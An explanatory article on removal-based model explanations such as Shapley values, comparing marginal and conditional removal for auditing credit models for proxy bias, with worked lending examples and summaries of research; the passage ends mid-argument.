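# Using model explanations to detect bias from sensitive attributes and to discover real-world relationships from data

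## How explanations score a feature by removing it

A removal-based explanation shows which inputs affect a machine-learning model's output. An analyst simulates withholding an input, compares the output with and without it, and turns the difference into a score. Auditors can use these scores to look for the influence of race or sex on a model's predictions. Scientists can use them to look for real-world relationships, such as which genes are associated with a patient's response to a drug. The definitions of these scores come partly from statistics and partly from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among players.

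### Models, features and proxies

Suppose a bank wants to know which loan applicants will repay. It uses twenty years of records to train a model, a function $f$ that takes some facts about an applicant, called features, and returns an estimated probability of repayment. The features are whether the applicant has a steady job, whether their debts are low, the length of their credit history, and their postcode. Training adjusts $f$ until its outputs closely fit the past outcomes, so a good model's estimate is close to the true share of repayers among people with the same feature values.

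The bank's records have no column for race. Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic whose use in decisions is restricted by law or ethics. Many researchers call this a "sensitive attribute". Which characteristics count depends on the law. For American lenders, the federal rules on equal credit opportunity, published in the eCFR, cover race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance.

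Removing the column for race from a dataset does not remove all the information about race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system is not given race but ends up predicting default from postcode, which looks neutral. Where people of different races live in different places, postcode is a proxy for race. A proxy is a feature, or a set of features, from which one can partly or wholly infer a protected attribute. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), of the American lending company Upstart, gives surnames and occupations as other examples. Sharma also points out that the length of a credit history may be both valuable to a lender and a proxy for age.

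Proxies can also work in combination. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) point out that a name on a CV or a browsing history can reveal a person's gender, so they call "fairness through unawareness", the policy of deleting the protected column, ineffective. They measure the combined strength of all the proxies in a dataset by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features and recording how well it separates the groups. Sharma prefers to examine each feature's most revealing values, because an average can hide them. For example, a yes/no feature might be "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. Its overall association with the group may be weak, but every "yes" identifies a member with certainty, and a flexible model can treat those few people differently.

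American credit law now uses the word "proxy" more narrowly. Under the 2026 official interpretation quoted in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the law covers a neutral criterion only if it functions as a proxy and someone designed or applied it with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected characteristic. The statistical sense of the word does not involve intention, which a removal-based score cannot detect.

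### The three choices behind every method

The natural way for the bank to test how much the postcode matters to $f$ is to remove it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a way to look for a cause by comparing a case where it is present with a case where it is absent. But $f$ cannot run without a postcode, so an analyst has to simulate its absence, and there are many ways to do so.

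Covert and colleagues found 26 published methods that rely on removing features and showed that three choices define each one: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the effects. Six of the 26 illustrate the range.

| Method | How it removes features | What it measures | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Averages over marginal or conditional values | One prediction | Shapley value |
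| SAGE | Averages over conditional values | Error over a whole dataset | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Averages over marginal values | Error over a whole dataset | Removes one feature at a time |
| Occlusion | Puts in zeros | One prediction | Removes one feature at a time |
| LIME (for tables) | Draws replacement values | One prediction | Fits a simple additive model |
| L2X | Trains a surrogate model | Departure from the full prediction | Selects a small set of features |

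The simplest removal rules replace the feature's value with a fixed one, such as zero or the feature's average. Others draw replacement values and average the resulting outputs, and some train another model that can handle missing features. Covert and colleagues require that a removed feature's actual value have no effect on the result. Two well-known techniques fail this requirement. Blurring part of an image leaves large shapes such as mountains visible, and LIME, when applied to tables, draws replacements in a way that depends on the value it is supposed to hide.

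An analyst may measure how removing a feature changes a single output, such as one applicant's probability of repayment, or how it changes the model's error, for one person or averaged over a dataset. An auditor should distinguish between the two, since a feature can change predictions a lot without making them more accurate.

Explanations need a summary because a model with $d$ features has $2^d$ subsets of them, which is sixteen for the bank's four features and more than a million for twenty. The summary that takes the least computation removes each feature from the full set, one at a time. Its scores are misleading when features overlap. If the bank recorded both the postcode and the name of the district, removing either one would change little because the other would still be there, and both could score near zero even if the pair mattered a good deal.

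The three choices are independent, so they can be combined freely. Covert and colleagues combined them into 30 explanation methods and compared the scores for 256 people, using a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Filling the gaps with default values, or with values drawn evenly from each feature's range, gave scores far from those of the other removal rules, which were relatively similar to one another. That similarity may be due more to the census data than to the rules. Drawing the withheld features together from the dataset gave nearly the same scores as drawing each of them separately. The researchers attributed this to features that are only weakly related, or to a model that does not capture the relations. The same agreement can't be assumed for data in which features are closely related, such as postcode and race.

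### Two ways to fill the gap

Let $D$ be the full set of features, $x$ the values for one applicant, and $S$ the subset of features the analyst treats as known. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The average runs over possible values of the withheld features, $X_{\bar S}$, and the two main removal rules differ in where those values come from.

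Marginal removal ignores what is known about the applicant when it fills the gap:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

In practice, an analyst keeps the applicant's known values $x_S$, copies the withheld values from other, randomly chosen people in the dataset, runs the model on each composite and averages the outputs. This rule is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold".

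Conditional removal fills the gap with values that are likely given the known ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Conditional removal averages only over people who share the applicant's known values. Researchers also call it "observational" or "on-manifold" removal. Suppose the model did use age, and the analyst withholds it for an applicant with a thirty-year credit history. Marginal removal will sometimes fill in an age of 22, so the model scores a person who cannot exist. Conditional removal fills in the ages that people with thirty-year histories actually have. To do this, the analyst must also estimate from the data how the withheld features depend on the known ones, for every subset $S$.

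Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent of one another. Researchers disagree about which one an explanation should use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) finds that the marginal version is dominant in recent work and in the most widely used software.

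### The Shapley value

The value function gives one number for each subset of features. The most popular way of turning those numbers into one score per feature is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time, in random order. Each time a feature comes to light, the average output moves from $v(S)$ to $v(S \cup \{i\})$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average size of its move over all possible orders:

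$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$ when every order is equally likely.

With two features one can do the sum by hand. Let the bank's model use only the steady job and the low debts, and let it give these probabilities of repayment:

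| | Debts high | Debts low |
|---|---|---|
| No steady job | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Steady job | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Half of all applicants have a steady job, and half have low debts. The two are independent, so the four combinations are equally common. The applicant in question has both a steady job and low debts, and the model returns 0.90.

If neither feature is known, the average output is taken over all four cells, so $v(\varnothing) = 0.60$. If only the job is known, the average covers the bottom row, and $v(\text{job}) = 0.75$. If only the debts are known, it covers the right-hand column, and $v(\text{debts}) = 0.70$. If both are known, $v = 0.90$. Because the features are independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same four numbers.

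The two features can be added in two orders. Adding the steady job first raises the average from 0.60 to 0.75, an increase of 0.15. Adding it second raises the average from 0.70 to 0.90, an increase of 0.20. The job's Shapley value is the mean of these increases, 0.175. For the debts, the increases are 0.10 and 0.15, so the Shapley value is 0.125. The two Shapley values add up to 0.30, the difference between this applicant's 0.90 and the average of 0.60. Removing one feature at a time from the full set would have given scores of 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 0.35 instead of 0.30.

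The exact division is one of four properties, or axioms, and Shapley proved that only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Efficiency requires that the scores add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. Symmetry gives the same score to two features that make the same difference to every subset. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that never changes $v$. Additivity means that if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

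The bank's example illustrates the proof. The value function, measured from the starting average of 0.60, is the sum of three simpler functions. The first equals 0.15 when the job is known, the second equals 0.10 when the debts are known, and the third equals 0.05 only when both are known. The dummy axiom and efficiency assign the 0.15 to the job and the 0.10 to the debts. Symmetry and efficiency split the 0.05 evenly, since neither feature produces it alone. By additivity, the scores are the sums of these shares, again 0.175 for the job and 0.125 for the debts. Any value function can be split this way, whatever the number of features, so only one set of scores satisfies the axioms.

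The four Shapley axioms don't specify which value function $v$ to use. Changing the rule for removing features changes $v$, so two analysts can report different Shapley values for the same model and the same applicant, and both can be correct.

### Why conditional removal has a special standing

The disagreement appears when jobs and debts are no longer independent. Suppose half of the applicants still have a steady job and half still have low debts, but the two now tend to go together. Of all applicants, 40 per cent have both, 40 per cent have neither, 10 per cent have only a steady job, and 10 per cent have only low debts. The model has not changed, but its average output over all applicants is now 0.63.

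If we know only that an applicant has a steady job, marginal removal still treats low and high debts as equally likely and gives 0.75. Conditional removal uses the fact that 80 per cent of people with steady jobs have low debts, and gives 0.84. If we know only that an applicant lacks a steady job, marginal removal gives 0.45 and conditional removal gives 0.42.

Half of the applicants have a steady job and half do not, so each pair of figures should average to the overall 0.63. The conditional figures, 0.84 and 0.42, average to 0.63. The marginal figures average to 0.60, so they are inconsistent with the model's average over the same applicants if they are read as probabilities.

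Covert and colleagues turned this observation into a general result. They start from the fact that a model's output is usually an estimate of a probability or, for a numerical outcome such as income, of an average. On that reading $v(S)$ should be an estimate of the same kind, made from fewer features. The laws of probability then tie the estimates together. The probability of repayment given a steady job must be the average of the probabilities for each level of debt, weighted by how common each level is among people with steady jobs:

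$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\; q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$$

The model gives the first factor on the right and the data distribution gives the second, so together they determine the left side. Covert and colleagues call a removal rule consistent with a data distribution if its estimates satisfy these laws. They prove, for both classification and numerical prediction, that exactly one rule is consistent with any given distribution. For the true distribution, that rule is conditional removal.

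Some other rules are consistent with a distribution that is not the true one. If the bank's analyst drew each withheld feature separately, the average with nothing known would be 0.60 and the contradiction would disappear, but the numbers would describe an imaginary population in which jobs and debts are independent. Replacing features with fixed defaults is consistent with a population in which everyone has the default values. The standard marginal rule is consistent with the true distribution only if the features are independent.

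Consistency does not make the model's predictions correct. Suppose the bank's model gives 0.90 to applicants with steady jobs and low debts, but only 70 per cent of them repay. Conditional removal will give that mistaken 0.90 the proper weight in its averages, and every $v(S)$ computed from it will contain the error. The result also applies only when the output is read as a probability or an average. Someone who only wants to know how the formula $f$ responds when one of its inputs changes is not asking for an estimate from partial information, so the numbers do not need to obey this law.

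### The claim and its warning

Covert and colleagues conclude from this result that explanations consistent with the observed data can give "well-grounded insight into intrinsic statistical relationships in the data". They say these explanations can help find hidden influences on a model, such as bias from sensitive attributes, and help researchers use machine learning to discover real-world relationships.

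Suppose an auditor checking the bank's model for bias adds each applicant's race as a column, although $f$ does not use it. Under conditional removal, knowing an applicant's race changes which postcodes are likely, and the postcode changes the output. The average output given race therefore generally differs from the overall average, so race can receive a nonzero score. Under marginal removal, race always scores zero, because $f$ does not use race and the rule fills in the postcode without regard to it.

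Discovering real-world relationships also requires the model to be optimal, meaning that its output equals the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. $v(S)$ then describes repayment itself, not just the bank model's predictions of it, and the scores measure the information that the features carry about the outcome. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that models are rarely optimal, but argue that the usual training methods at least push them towards optimality.

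However, they warn that features may appear important even if the model does not use them "in a functional sense". They suggest that other removal rules may be preferable for anyone more interested in how the model calculates its predictions. For example, the auditor's score for race can show that the bank's predictions differ along racial lines, even though $f$ does not take race as an input.

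## Choosing between the model's formula and the information it uses

The right removal rule depends on what an analyst wants to know. Marginal removal suits an engineer who wants to predict how the bank model's output will change when someone alters an input. Conditional removal suits an auditor who wants to know how much an applicant's race reveals about the model's output for that applicant.

Researchers first argued over which rule is right in general. Most of the main arguments date from 2019 and 2020, though *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

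### The case for marginal removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, objected to conditional removal with a very small example. In the bank's terms, suppose a model returns 1 for applicants with a steady job and 0 for everyone else. It also receives a column for regular payroll deposits but ignores it. Half of the applicants have a steady job, and exactly those applicants have payroll deposits. For an applicant with both, the value functions are:

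| What the analyst knows | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steady job | 1 | 1 |
| Payroll deposits | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal removal gives the steady job a Shapley value of 0.5 and the deposits zero. Under conditional removal, knowing about the deposits is as good as knowing about the job, so each feature gets 0.25, even though the model ignores the deposits.

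Shapley's axioms allow this. His dummy axiom requires a score of zero only for a feature that never changes the value function $v$, and under conditional removal the deposits change $v$ from 0.5 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the axiom should apply to the model itself, so that a feature must score zero if its value never affects $f$, whatever the other features are. Marginal removal always satisfies this unused-feature axiom, but conditional removal can violate it.

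Sundararajan and Najmi warn that even if a model follows a rule against using a feature, a large conditional score for that feature could persuade a fairness reviewer that the model is sensitive to it. They found that conditional removal gave nonzero scores to seven features that a linear model of diabetes progression did not use. The model was trained on data from 442 patients with ten features.

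Janzing and colleagues support marginal removal with an argument about causes. They distinguish between an applicant's real attributes and the values that someone enters into the model. In real life, a person who gets a steady job may pay off debts as a result. In the computer, typing "steady job" into one field leaves the debt field as it was. Judea Pearl's theory of causality writes such an intervention with the operator $do$. If $Y$ is the model's output, then

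$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument's only causal assumption is that a model's inputs cause its output, which is true of any computer program. The argument therefore supports no conclusion about whether steady jobs cause people to repay loans.

Lundberg and Lee, who created the SHAP software, defined their scores by conditional removal in 2017. Conditional averages were hard to compute, so they used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal averages were the right quantity all along, and they wrote their paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve the approximation.

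They also ran experiments with linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They defined a feature's correct score as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal scores came closer to this than conditional scores did, on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data. But for a linear model, this reference value is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments show that the two rules give noticeably different numbers, not which rule is right.

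Sundararajan and Najmi raise a more practical objection about sparse data. If the bank records income to the cent, there may be nobody else with this applicant's income to average over. If every one of the applicant's values is unique, any single feature identifies the applicant, and the average over matching people is just the applicant's own prediction. Whichever feature comes first in the order then gets all the credit, so averaged over all orders, the features get equal scores. An applicant with a prediction of 0.90, an overall average of 0.60 and four such features would get 0.075 for each, whatever the model does with them. Averaging over similar people instead of identical ones avoids this, but then the scores depend on how similar the people must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide that.

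### The case for conditional removal

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object that marginal removal tests a model on impossible combinations of different people's feature values, such as a 22-year-old with a thirty-year credit history. Realistic inputs occupy a region called the data manifold, and when features are closely related, most of these combinations fall outside it. Training does not constrain the model's outputs there, so they may be close to arbitrary, but the marginal averages still include them.

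Two models can therefore treat every real person identically and still get different marginal scores. In the payroll example, a model that used only the deposits would produce the same output for each applicant as the model that uses only the job. Marginal removal would give all the credit to the deposits in the first model and to the job in the second, while conditional removal would give both models the same scores. Frye and colleagues see this as a danger for audits, because if other features determine a person's sex, a developer can replace the sex column with a calculation from those features. The marginal score for sex then falls to zero, although the predictions and any bias in them remain. The researchers produced something close to this with census data.

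To find out how often marginal explanations go wrong, Frye and colleagues created a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 artificial records, each with 20 features and a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99 per cent of the records, all 20 features were noisy readings of the hidden value. In the remaining 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model called an isolation forest learned to detect the outliers and classified every record correctly.

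The correct explanation of an outlier is that its first five features disagree with the other fifteen. Frye and colleagues therefore counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five largest scores. Under marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level tested and two thirds at the highest. Conditional removal had a far lower error rate at every level.

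Splicing caused the errors. When an analyst keeps some readings near 1 and fills in the rest from a record with readings near 0, the result looks like an outlier even if both original records were normal. The marginal averages included many of these artificial outliers, which obscured the features that made the real outlier unusual.

This is strong evidence against marginal removal for models that detect unusual combinations, but it probably overstates the problem for simpler models. A linear model extends predictably to any combination of inputs, so splices do much less harm. The researchers also knew the exact distribution of their data and could calculate the conditional averages from it. With real data, an analyst has to estimate them, which adds errors that this experiment did not include.

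In another test, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on real measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish, to classify the animals as younger or older than the median age. They used Shapley values to divide the network's accuracy among the features, seven of which were closely related lengths and weights. Marginal removal gave one feature a large negative share, as if it were making the model worse, but conditional removal did not.

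In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the objection to unrealistic inputs depends on the purpose of the analysis. The paper calls their use "a genuine cost rather than a modeling convenience" when the goal is to learn which features carry information about the prediction. Their use may be acceptable when the goal is to learn the effect of changing an input.

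### A fatal conflict, or two uses

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, accept the objections to both rules and call the choice between them a "catch-22". Marginal removal relies on the model's behaviour on inputs unlike any in its training data. Conditional removal requires the analyst to model how all the features depend on one another, and its scores change with the features the analyst includes.

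The bank example shows that the scores depend on which features are listed. With independent features, the steady job scored 0.175 and the low debts 0.125. Suppose the bank now stores the job in two identical columns. Under conditional removal, each copy scores 0.083 and the debts score 0.133. The model's predictions have not changed, but the debts now score higher than either job column. The two copies together score 0.167, which is still less than the original 0.175. Kumar and colleagues point out that one such column might be a protected attribute and the other a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly. Two auditors of the same model would then report different numbers if one included both columns and the other did not. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are generally unsuitable as measures of feature importance, except in narrow settings where they have a clear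 interpretation.

In reply, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each rule is meaningful when used for the right purpose. Scott Lundberg, one of the creators of SHAP, is a co-author. The paper calls marginal scores "true to the model" because only features that the model uses can receive credit, and conditional scores "true to the data" because related features share the credit.

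Chen and colleagues tested the "true to the model" case on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. A rejected applicant may want to know what to change to get a loan under the lender's model. They trained a logistic regression to predict default. It adds up weighted features to produce the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, once with marginal removal and once with conditional removal. They then followed each ranking, resetting up to ten features to their averages one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default much faster than following the conditional one.

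The marginal scores had to do well on this test. In a logistic regression, a feature's marginal Shapley value, measured in log odds, is its weight times its distance from the average. Resetting the feature to the average removes exactly that amount. Conditional scores give some of the credit to related features that have little or no weight in the formula, and resetting those features barely changes the prediction. The experiment therefore illustrates what marginal scores measure, but it provides little independent evidence that they make better explanations. It also concerns only the model's prediction. Applicants can't reset their age, and changing an entry on a form may not improve their ability to repay.

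For the "true to the data" case, Chen and colleagues used gene-expression data with a simulated drug response, and conditional scores recovered more of the relevant genes. They also trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, conditional removal gave it a nonzero score even though the model did not use it, and the other features' scores fell. This violates the unused-feature axiom, but Chen and colleagues think it might help detect bias, since a model can also depend on an excluded protected attribute through related features. They note that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find such features.

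Their reply explains why an analyst might choose one rule over the other, but the technical problems Kumar and colleagues identified remain. A duplicate column still changes the conditional scores, and marginal removal still produces impossible applicants. The reply does, however, remove the need for a single correct rule. Sarpong and Commey take a similar view in their survey of attribution methods. They write that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They advise researchers to report the value function along with the scores.

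### Restricting marginal removal to plausible inputs

Some researchers have tried to keep the causal reading of marginal removal without the impossible inputs. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiplied the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that outputs for very rare inputs count for little. They also weakened the unused-feature axiom so that it requires a score of zero only for features that affect neither the model's output nor the density. But the scores then explain the product of output and density, which can behave quite differently from the model. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give an example in which the only feature the model uses gets a score of zero, because its effect on the density exactly cancels its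 effect on the output.

Taufiq and colleagues proposed a different compromise, which they call ManifoldShap. The analyst fills in the withheld features as in marginal removal, discards every composite that falls outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of plausible inputs, and averages the model's outputs over the rest:

$$v_{\mathcal{Z}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\big]$$

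Suppose the analyst draws ten ages for the applicant with a thirty-year credit history, and three are too young for such a history. Marginal removal averages the model's output over all ten ages, while ManifoldShap averages it over only the seven plausible ones. Conditional removal also weights each age by how common it is among people with thirty-year histories. To decide which altered records are plausible, the analyst can train a classifier to tell them from real ones, or estimate the density of the data and exclude records below a minimum density.

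Taufiq and colleagues compared the rules on 500 simulated cases with two strongly correlated features and a model that simply returned one of them. ManifoldShap gave the unused feature the larger score in 4 per cent of cases, conditional removal in more than 30 per cent, and marginal removal in none. They then altered the model so that it also used the other feature, but only outside a region estimated to contain 99.9 per cent of the data. The model's test error stayed at zero. Marginal removal now gave the other feature the larger score in more than half of cases, compared with about 10 per cent for ManifoldShap.

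They also repeated an attack that other researchers had designed to hide discrimination from explanations. They built models that used only race for plausible inputs and switched to two invented columns for implausible ones. One model used the COMPAS dataset, which covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and another used data on crime in American communities. Marginal removal ranked an invented column first more often than race. So did conditional removal, because the researchers had made the invented columns correlate with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an invented column first.

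These comparisons count a conditional score for an unused feature as a mistake, so they rely on the axiom that supporters of conditional removal reject. They are better evidence of a weakness in ordinary marginal removal, because slightly changing a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs was enough to reverse the rankings that marginal removal produced.

ManifoldShap's scores depend on the region $\mathcal{Z}$. With a large region, the scores are close to ordinary marginal scores and similarly vulnerable to manipulation. A small region gives more protection, but it discards many composites and makes the scores reflect the effect of changing an input less accurately.

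A feature that the model does not use is also no longer guaranteed a score of zero. Suppose the bank's model uses credit history but not age. Once the analyst knows that an applicant is 22, every composite with a thirty-year credit history is implausible, so the average output changes and age gets a nonzero score. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature still scores zero if a composite's plausibility does not depend on that feature. This result also limits what an auditor can learn from the method. People of every race live in most postcodes, so few combinations of race and postcode are implausible, and an unused race feature could score close to zero even where postcode is a strong proxy for race.

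### Eight versions in front of fraud reviewers

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the mathematical differences between the rules matter to people who have to act on an explanation. It compared eight versions of the Shapley value. The researchers work at the University of Porto and Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, including real card payments. For each case, participants saw a model's risk score and usually a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values; some cases had no explanation, for comparison. They decided whether the case was a risk, and reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear.

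The odds ratios for five of the eight versions appear below. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio above 1 means better odds than with no explanation. The clarity ratios use the average explanation as the baseline instead.

| How the version fills in withheld features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, drawn together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
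| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

None of the eight versions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Conditional removal, average values and a version based on counterfactual cases all made participants significantly more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that greater confidence without a significant gain in accuracy could lead to automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its performance justifies. Participants found the explanations clearest when the values of withheld features came from separate marginal draws, although this produces less realistic inputs than the other marginal version.

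The study also examined standard metrics for evaluating explanations without human readers. Deletion measures how quickly a model becomes uncertain as researchers remove the features with the highest scores. Other metrics measure how stable the scores are under small changes to the input, or how far they concentrate on a few features. Better results on these metrics did not correlate with greater clarity or confidence among participants. The researchers report that participants were less confident when the scores concentrated on a few features, contrary to the common belief that short explanations are easier to understand. They recommend using the metrics to debug explanations, and testing with people to find out whether the explanations help.

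There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking of the eight versions. First, to produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate each version's scores. The networks identified the correct top feature 80 per cent of the time for ordinary marginal removal but only 63 per cent for conditional removal, so participants saw less accurate approximations of the conditional explanations. Second, participants judged individual cases, and the study did not test how well the explanations help an auditor look for racial patterns in a model's outputs.

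### Matching the rule to the question

Access to the model can determine the choice. Marginal removal requires running the model on composite inputs, which an outsider usually can't do with a lender's private system. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) introduces a method that estimates attributions from recorded inputs and predictions alone. It argues that attributions "true to the data" are the only coherent target in this situation, because models that make the same predictions can have different Shapley values.

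With full access, the choice depends on what the analyst wants to find out:

| Question | Removal rule | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs would change this model's output if someone altered them? | Marginal | The averages may include impossible inputs |
| Does the formula respond to a particular column? | Marginal | A zero does not rule out proxies |
| Which inputs matter if the model may behave strangely on unrealistic cases? | Marginal, restricted to plausible inputs | The scores depend on the region chosen |
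| Do the outputs carry information about an attribute the model never receives? | Conditional | A nonzero score does not mean that the formula uses the attribute |
| Which features carry information about the real outcome? | Conditional, with a model close to optimal | Related features share the credit |

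## Measuring the influence of an attribute the model does not use

Conditional removal can give a score to an attribute that the model never receives, so an auditor can use it to measure how much that attribute reveals about the model's outputs. The auditor adds the attribute to the list of features to explain, leaves the model unchanged, and computes conditional attributions for the whole list.

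Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, pursued the same aim with a different technique. They distinguished the direct influence of a feature, which an auditor can measure by scrambling its column, from the indirect influence it has through other features. Their example was redlining, in which lenders used zip code but not race to decide on housing loans. Scrambling a race column would not detect the indirect influence of race on these decisions, because they never depended on that column.

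### The procedure

Let $A$ be the protected attribute and $f$ the model. The audit has four steps:

1. Obtain a dataset that records both $A$ and the model's inputs for the same people.
2. Write a short function that accepts the inputs together with $A$, discards $A$, and passes the rest to the model, so that $\tilde f(x, a) = f(x)$.
3. Estimate the conditional value function $v(S)$ for subsets of the extended list, including subsets that contain $A$.
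4. Calculate the Shapley value of every feature on the list.

The model needs no retraining and its outputs don't change, so the scores still add up to the difference between this person's output and the average output. Any score given to $A$ therefore changes the combined score of the model's real inputs by an equal and opposite amount.

With real data, the third step is the hardest because the analyst has to estimate how the features depend on one another. Using the wrong software at this step can also make the audit misleading. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, reviewed the common packages for computing Shapley values and found that almost all produce only marginal scores. One version of TreeSHAP, an algorithm for models built from decision trees, aims at conditional scores, but its estimates are often severely biased. An analyst who adds an age column and runs a typical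 package on its default settings will get a score of zero for age, and could mistake this for evidence that the model is free of age bias.

Jullum and colleagues wrote the R package shapr and its Python companion, shaprpy, to estimate conditional scores for any kind of model. The SHAP package's documentation also describes a conditional option for linear models, which the user selects through the "masker", the component that fills in withheld features. The Independent masker credits only features that the model uses, while the Impute masker shares credit among correlated features.

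### A model with one input

Suppose a lender's model uses only the length of an applicant's credit history, $X_1$, and returns a score of $f = 2X_1$ points. The protected attribute $A$ is the applicant's age. Both $X_1$ and $A$ are standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Older people tend to have longer credit histories, so suppose the two variables are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6.

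The applicant is one standard deviation above average on both, so $x_1 = 1$ and $a = 1$. The model gives this person 2 points, and the average over all applicants is 0.

The two removal rules differ only when the analyst knows the applicant's age but not the credit history. Marginal removal fills in histories from applicants of every age, so the average output is 0. Conditional removal fills in histories only from applicants of the same age. In a joint normal distribution with these units, the average history among people of age $a$ is the correlation times $a$, which is 0.6 here, so the average output is $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$.

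| What the analyst knows | $v(S)$, marginal removal | $v(S)$, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Credit history | 2 | 2 |
| Age | 0 | 1.2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Under marginal removal, learning the age never changes the average output, so age scores 0 and credit history scores 2. Under conditional removal, learning the age first raises the average from 0 to 1.2. Learning it after the credit history changes nothing, because the history alone determines the output. Each order has a weight of one half:

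$$\phi_A = \tfrac12(1.2 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 2) = 0.6$$

$$\phi_{X_1} = \tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 1.2) = 1.4$$

Both pairs of scores add up to the applicant's 2 points. The marginal scores describe the formula, which does not use age, while the conditional scores describe what someone could learn about the output from each fact.

The same calculation for any applicant gives $\phi_A = 0.6a$ and $\phi_{X_1} = 2x_1 - 0.6a$. Four applicants show how to read these scores:

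| Credit history | Age | Output | Conditional score for history | Conditional score for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −2.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 2.6 | −0.6 |

The applicant in the second row is older than average but has a short credit history. Age scores 0.6 even though the model gives this person a low output. The positive score means that people of this age tend to get high outputs, not that this applicant benefited from being older. For the applicant in the third row, age scores zero because people of average age get average outputs.

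Positive and negative scores for age cancel out over the whole population, so their average is zero. To summarize the dataset, an auditor can instead average the absolute values of the scores, which gives about 0.48 here, or report the average score for each age group.

### Half the group gap

The group gap is the difference between a group's average output and the overall average. For applicants as old as the one in the example, it is 1.2 points. Age's score is only half of that, because in half of the orders the credit history comes first, and age then adds nothing.

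Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that this holds for any model with one input and one unused feature:

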